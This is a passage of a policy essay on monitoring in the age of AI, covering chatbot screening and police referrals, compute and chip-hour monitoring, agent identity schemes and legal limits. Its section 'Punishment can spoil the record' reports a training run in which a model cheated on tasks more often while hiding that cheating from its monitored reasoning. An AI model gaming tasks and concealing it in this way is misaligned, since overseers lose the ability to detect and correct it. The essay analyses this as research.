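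Bostrom calculates that if this monitoring cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world income. At about 38 cents per person per day, it would be less than half the price of ICE's phone app, which does far less.

Bostrom uses the tag to show what it would take to stop every individual who might use such a technology. He leaves open whether black balls exist and does not say whether surveillance on this scale would be desirable overall. He warns that it could protect despots, help intolerant majorities and make people blandly conventional. Even a system built for emergencies and left mostly unused would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for a bad government to switch on. Futurism quotes him telling a TED audience that mass surveillance has "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

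Critics dispute that such a system would prevent catastrophe. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author argues that universal surveillance is unnecessary, because vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease, and insufficient, because a government that sees everything may not use its power to protect people. Defenders reply that Bostrom is analysing the idea rather than recommending it, and that his scenario assumes cheaper defences have failed. That is a fair reading, but it means the case for the tag depends heavily on that assumption.

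Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that totalitarian repression may create some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. The worry is plausible but has little evidence behind it, since his main illustration is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

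Screening chatbot conversations is more like the freedom tag than the ankle tag. A court is supposed to have a reason for tagging a particular person, whereas the freedom tag covers everyone because nobody knows in advance who is dangerous. Chatbot companies screen all their users for the same reason. They also escalate cases in the same order, from software to a reviewer and, in rare cases, to the police. But the companies see only what people type, and people can stop using the product.

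Bostrom suggests that near-total surveillance could develop by drift, because each increase is convenient. Tagging gives this idea only limited support, because after almost four decades of growth, American authorities were tagging only about one adult in a thousand in 2021.

### Can governments watch data centres without watching people?

Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers. Compute monitoring applies the same idea to AI. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that governments can detect large collections of AI chips, count the chips and withhold them, and that only a few companies make them.

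*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks modelled on those that banks perform. The checks would apply only to customers who directly buy large amounts of computing, so very few people would be affected. LCFI, a research centre at Cambridge, summarises an estimate that advanced data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. When GPT-4 was a leading model, Heim estimated that probably fewer than 30 organisations ordered more than 1,000 chips for a few months. There must be more now, but still very few compared with the number of chatbot users.

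Inspectors could also learn a lot from data centres themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips in separate data centres, so that inspectors can learn from a site's power use without involving anyone else's computing. Inspectors could check randomly chosen racks for tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images to find hidden sites. None of these methods records where a person goes or what anyone asks a chatbot.

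The privacy problem begins when a government wants to know what the chips are used for. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, points to the reporting rule that the United States proposed for cloud companies in 2024. The number of chips doesn't show whether a model could help with cyberattacks, so a cloud company might have to examine the customer's data. Many customers encrypt that data and keep the keys, so the company might have to build a way around the encryption to comply, which could expose other customers too. Lu thinks American courts would probably accept reports of chip use and customers' identities but reject a compulsory way around encryption.

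*Draconian measures can increase the risk* makes a related objection to the common comparison between AI chips and uranium. A government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use electricity generated from it, but AI chips are general-purpose tools. The essay's author, who advised the US government on chip exports, spent months looking for a way to detect only dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The essay still accepts some export controls and customer checks.

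Monitoring could spread to smaller users if training needs less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. After four years, the model would need one eighty-first as much. A regulator who still wanted to catch it would have to lower the reporting threshold by the same factor, which would bring in many harmless projects. According to the summary of Heim's interview, tracking every dangerous cluster of chips would eventually become "both impractical and invasive". Developers could also split a large project into pieces below the threshold, giving regulators another reason to lower it.

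Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few developers as long as more computing power keeps improving results. This answers the concern if only the most capable models are dangerous, but it is much less reassuring if a fixed level of capability is enough to make a model dangerous, because more people will be able to train such a model each year.

Supporters therefore have a good case for a register of large customers, though critics argue convincingly against checking what each customer is doing. Regulators who collect less also learn less, as Lu admits, and this is the most likely source of pressure to collect more.

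### Forecasts and what would disprove them

The four kinds of AI monitoring probably have different futures. The percentages here are rough judgements.

If another chatbot user commits a widely reported killing, and the company had flagged the user without telling the police, there is about an 85% chance that at least one major company will loosen its criteria for referring users to the police within a year. Tumbler Ridge put strong pressure on companies to report more users, and people who are wrongly reported have little influence. Without such a killing, companies will more likely expand their screening of conversations by adding new categories of behaviour and keeping longer records.

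If a large country sets a minimum age for chatbots, there is about a 70% chance that the main services there will require most adults to provide a selfie or an identity document within a year of the law taking effect. Teenagers will try to evade weaker checks, and legislators will dislike seeing them succeed. The forecast is wrong if most adults can still get full access without providing either. If no large country passes such a law, ordinary users will probably still be able to use chatbots without proving who they are, because companies don't want to drive them away.

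**Compute monitoring.** There is about an 80% chance that the United States will not require cloud companies to inspect customers' private data or models before the end of 2028, provided nobody causes serious harm with a model trained below the reporting thresholds. It will probably monitor more data centres and customers in the meantime. A rule that made cloud companies decrypt customers' work, or examine it to judge its purpose, would prove the forecast wrong. If a small model caused a disaster, the companies' objections to inspections would carry much less weight.

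If the law lets employers use AI agent logs for any purpose, there is about a 75% chance that many large employers will be using them to assess or discipline staff by the end of 2028. Employers already have the logs and need nobody's permission to search them. The prediction would be wrong if a good survey of large employers found that fewer than one in ten used the logs this way. The survey would have to include workers as well as managers, since a company may not admit why it opened the logs.

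## Which safeguards could work for AI monitoring?

Limits on what a monitoring system collects are usually more dependable than promises about how people will use the records. But more useful evidence can also be lost under such limits, because a record nobody kept can't help the police find an attacker or show that a country has broken a treaty. The main limits that authorities have tried on tagging, or that critics have asked for, have counterparts in AI monitoring.

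| Limit | Version for AI monitoring | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity test | A company or agency must show that nothing less intrusive would work | Whoever wants the monitoring also judges whether it is necessary |
| Narrow threshold | Cloud companies report only the largest users of computing power | Smaller users learn to train dangerous models, so regulators lower the threshold |
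| Purpose limit | Managers may not use safety logs to rank staff | Nobody checks the searches, or another law overrides the limit |
| Expiry date | A monitoring power ends after two years unless legislators renew it | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Published counts | Companies publish the number of flags, bans and referrals | The totals don't show how many were mistakes |
| Independent audit | Outsiders examine a random sample of cases | The sample is too small to find rare errors, or the auditors can't force changes |

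### Who decides that monitoring is necessary?

England's substitution test for bail was weak because the judge who wanted to tag a defendant also decided whether the alternative was custody. A necessity test for AI monitoring would have the same weakness if OpenAI or a ministry applied it to its own plans. A regulator could apply the test better by asking for evidence that others can check.

OpenAI has promised to get better at catching banned users who return. Checking everyone's identity documents would help, but it may be enough to compare new accounts with the phone numbers and payment details of banned ones. OpenAI could test this on accounts it already knows belonged to returning users. The company would struggle to justify demanding documents from everyone if the comparison caught 95% of these accounts, but would have a much stronger case if it caught only 20%.

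Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include a kind of necessity test among five guardrails for compute monitoring and other controls on computing power:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI.
2. Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
3. Control computing only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.
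4. Periodically review which technologies the controls cover.
5. Give every control substantive and procedural safeguards, which could include limits on officials' powers and a right of appeal.

The third guardrail would probably rule out a lot of monitoring. A government has good reason to act before anyone builds a model that could help to start a pandemic, because a conviction afterwards can't undo the harm. The police can usually investigate an ordinary fraud after it happens. But the five guardrails are principles, and a government that wanted more monitoring could claim to have followed them all. Legislators would have to turn them into rules that a court could enforce.

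### Counting chip-hours without reading the work

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A cloud company could report a customer's name, the type and number of chips rented, the dates and the total chip-hours, without revealing anything about the customer's data or model.

A 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The threshold in chip-hours is then:

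10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

A developer with 100,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, while a university with 1,000 would need almost eight years. Such a rule would therefore exempt nearly everyone, and a regulator could check compliance largely from bills.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloud companies already hold most of the information needed for monitoring. Billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware can show how much computing a job took. They can probably also show whether the customer was training a large model or running a finished one. But a cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what the model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

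Chips could also help produce the report. O'Gara and colleagues describe security features that would let an outsider trust a chip's record of how much work it had done, where it was and which other chips it was working with. This would be useful when the AI developer owns the data centre, because there is no separate cloud company to confirm the record.

But similar features could do much more than count chips. Chips that can prove how many others they are working with could also be set to stop working in larger groups, and a licensing system could disable any chip without a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, since governments may need stronger powers if the risks grow. It also makes it easier to add further controls, which is how Volokh's limited street cameras led to face recognition. Leaving the extra functions out of the first chips may not be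 enough, because software updates could add some of them later. A law could require the manufacturer to publish every update before installing it, though customers would then wait longer for urgent security fixes.

### What American law would allow

The US Constitution would probably protect the content of customers' work better than records of how much computing they use. Lu bases this view partly on the Fourth Amendment, which generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In 1979, the Supreme Court let the police record dialled phone numbers, reasoning that the phone company already recorded them for its own business, but it distinguished the numbers from what callers said. Lu compares chip-hours and payment details to the dialled numbers, and encrypted training data to the conversation.

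The amendment also restrains only the government and those acting for it. A cloud company may search customers' files for its own reasons, but if a law makes it search them, courts may treat it as a government agent. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that Google was not a government agent when it searched for child abuse images, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. Lu therefore expects courts to uphold a duty to report known training runs more readily than a duty to inspect them. The same reasoning suggests that Congress would take less legal risk by requiring chatbot companies to report threats they have already found than by requiring them to screen every conversation.

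The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. Courts are fairly lenient about compulsory disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The number of chips a customer rented from a cloud company should easily qualify. But whether the customer's model could help with cyberattacks is a judgement, so a rule requiring the company to report it might face a much stricter test.

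Lu also argues that forcing a company to write software that bypasses its own encryption would be compelled speech, because computer code can express ideas and the company has publicly promised privacy. This part of the argument is less certain. Apple raised the issue in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts could settle it.

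If Lu is right, the Constitution limits how closely the government can monitor compute customers much more than how many it can monitor. Congress could cut the reporting threshold from 69 million chip-hours to 10,000, and reports about the extra customers would probably still be lawful. Keeping the threshold high would depend on ordinary legislation, which Congress can change.

### Splitting the identity of an agent's owner

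When an AI agent defrauds someone, the victim needs a way to find out who is responsible. Many companies that sell identity systems for agents want every agent tied to a named person or organisation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that would hide the owner's name from the businesses an agent deals with. Its operators planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026.

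Suppose a man wants an AI agent to order stock for his shop. He proves his identity with a face scan to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but not his name. The center links this number to his agent and issues a digital credential, which shows suppliers that the agent acts for a verified person. A supplier can demand the credential for each order and keep a record of it, but never learns his identity.

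If the agent cheats a supplier, a legal authority can order the center to hand over the reference number, and then order the ministry to match it to a name. Because the ministry doesn't know which agents the man has and the center doesn't know who he is, a thief would have to steal both databases to connect him to the agent.

But both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority that can give orders to both. Officials could start by tracing serious criminals and later trace people for minor offences or routine surveillance. He and colleagues call this function creep and concede that "it cannot be solved at the protocol layer", meaning by the technical design. They propose an independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers and published totals of traces. They do not claim that China has any of these.

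Splitting the information also makes the system harder to audit. Each agency can log its own step, but an auditor who combined the logs to follow a complete trace would hold the information that the design keeps apart. The system doesn't tell people when an authority has traced them. The center can also see all of one person's agents together, under the reference number, and can block them at the formal request of authorised government agencies. The rules on appeals are unsettled, according to He and colleagues.

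The paper predates the system's launch, so it has no data on use. It is unusually frank, given that its writers helped to build the system and work for organisations involved in running it. They also admit that a different design, in which several parties must combine cryptographic keys to identify anyone, would resist abuse better. In a country with independent courts, a judge could hold one of the keys.

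A chatbot company could borrow the idea on a smaller scale. Reviewers could read a flagged conversation without seeing the account holder's name, and a second team could reveal the name only after approving a referral. This would make it harder for a curious employee to look up a neighbour, though people often identify themselves in what they write. It also wouldn't stop the company's leaders from changing the rules.

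### Purpose limits in contracts

A contract can limit what a customer does with an AI model even if no law does. Such limits became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026, over whether the US Department of War could use AI models for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI signed a deal with the department. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post by an OpenAI employee on the blog Windows on Theory, gives a personal view of the deal.

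According to the post, both sides understand that the department will not use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing commercially available data about people in the United States. This matters because governments can buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. For now, OpenAI will not work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and has promised to announce any change.

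The deal does not cover mass surveillance of people abroad. It also does not apply to domestic agencies such as the FBI or ICE, the agency that runs the ankle-monitor programme.

Windows on Theory argues that technical safeguards and OpenAI's engineers on site will matter more than the contract's wording. Mass surveillance takes a huge number of requests, so a safeguard that missed many of them could still reveal the pattern. This is a good point, but much of the work is secret, so outsiders may never learn whether the safeguards worked. The two sides can also agree to change the contract, and the people it protects probably couldn't enforce it.

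A supplier may also struggle to insist on limits. Anthropic, which had an earlier defence contract, was facing possible designation as a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the government considers a security danger. The post calls this prospect "terrible". A law against using AI for domestic mass surveillance would apply whichever company supplied the model, and no single company would have to risk its business to defend the limit. Contractual limits are still better than none until Congress passes such a law.

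### More transparency or more reports to the police?

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argued against making AI companies report more users to police. He was writing shortly after Canadian ministers met OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. He accepted that reporting the user would have been better than a ban in that case, but said this was clear only in hindsight. He warned that if the threshold for reporting is too low, people could face police investigations over things they wrote in private. He also expected the same standards to spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

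Geist would instead make companies publish their full safety policies, including the standard for going beyond a ban, and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year. Outsiders could then judge a company by whether its process was sound and whether it followed that process. Canada's Bill C-34 includes the part about disclosing referral criteria.

The public-safety argument is that publishing a company's threshold for contacting the police doesn't protect anyone if the threshold is a bad one. A company sees only what a user types, while the police may know that the same person owns guns or has threatened a neighbour. The company may also prefer a threshold that spares it trouble. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

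The two sides are closer than they sound, because Geist would let the government set uniform standards if the published ones turned out to be too strict. Publishing first makes sense, since legislators can't sensibly change a threshold without knowing what it currently catches. But he does not explain how yearly totals would show that a threshold was too strict. A low number of referrals could mean that the company was missing dangerous people or that there were few to find.

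It would help if companies published more detailed figures, including how many conversations staff read, how many users they banned and how many they referred to the police in each country. The most useful figure would be how many referrals turned out to concern a real threat, which the police would have to supply.

Independent auditors could check individual cases, although they would find wrongful referrals much more easily than missed ones. In the earlier invented example, strict reviewers referred about 1,810 people, of whom about 1,000 were harmless. A random sample of 100 referrals would include about 55 harmless people. The reviewers also dismissed about 99,000 flagged users, of whom 90 were planning violence. A random sample of 1,000 dismissed cases would contain only about one of them, and the auditors might not recognise that person either.

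Auditors should therefore also examine the company's earlier decisions about any user who later attacks someone. Examining only these cases would push companies towards reporting more people, because every case would be one they had missed. Auditing a sample of referrals as well would correct for this.

### Expiry dates

Illinois judges often treat their 60-day reviews of tags as formalities, and legislators could renew an AI monitoring power just as casually. An expiry date works better if the power ends unless legislators renew it. If judges had to renew each tag, the tag would come off when a court forgot to hold the hearing.

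Automatic deletion also works without anyone having to remember to do it. It can still fail if another authority steps in, as when a court made OpenAI keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. A law could exempt safety records from such orders, but people with a genuine claim against the company would then lose evidence.

### Punishment can spoil the record

Much of what AI monitoring records is language, and a model can leave things out of its written reasoning, just as people can leave things out of the instructions they give it. Location tags don't have this problem, because a tagged person can't make GPS data less informative by changing what he says.

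Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any product. The run accidentally applied a penalty for cheating on tasks to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

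If the amount of cheating rose by the same 26%, the unmentioned cases roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 cases of cheating at the start. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the model was becoming more honest. This was one small run, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its cheating at the end, so the record was worse but still useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the finding to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

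People learn differently from models, but they also have reasons to avoid leaving evidence against themselves. If a manager uses agent logs to discipline staff, an engineer may not tell the agent that she caused the fault it is fixing, and the agent may then fix the wrong thing. A chatbot user who fears a visit from the police may stop describing violent thoughts, so the chatbot can't direct him to help.

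Companies can't ignore everything they find, and few people would want OpenAI to overlook a detailed murder plan to keep users candid. But companies can reserve punishment for serious and deliberate harm. American aviation regulators, for example, generally waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA. An employer could similarly promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes that appear in an AI agent's logs.

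### What the limits would cost

Strict limits would sometimes let a dangerous person go unnoticed. If OpenAI deleted flagged conversations after 30 days, for example, it could not recheck old bans like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's when it changed its referral criteria. Keeping them for two years would allow such checks, but OpenAI would also store the private conversations of many harmless people. A reasonable compromise might be to keep conversations that led to a ban for violence and delete those that reviewers dismissed.

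The information that compute monitoring must collect depends on what governments want to verify. Chip-hour reports could help enforce an agreed limit on the size of models, but not a ban on training models with data about dangerous viruses. To catch a developer who split a large job among several cloud companies, a regulator would also need every company's records on smaller customers.

Less monitoring can also lead to broader bans. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could reliably check where chips were and how they were being used, it might not need to extend export controls to more countries. A company in one of those countries might well accept a chip that reports its location if the alternative were having no chip.

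These drawbacks still seem acceptable for compute monitoring, at least while the most dangerous models need enormous amounts of computing. Chip-hour reports would reveal who could be training such a model, and a regulator could then question a few dozen companies instead of inspecting everyone's work. The choice is harder for chatbot conversations, because people can die if a warning is missed, and no count can replace reading what someone wrote. Banning the use of agent logs to rank staff would reduce safety very little, since investigators could still read the logs after an accident.
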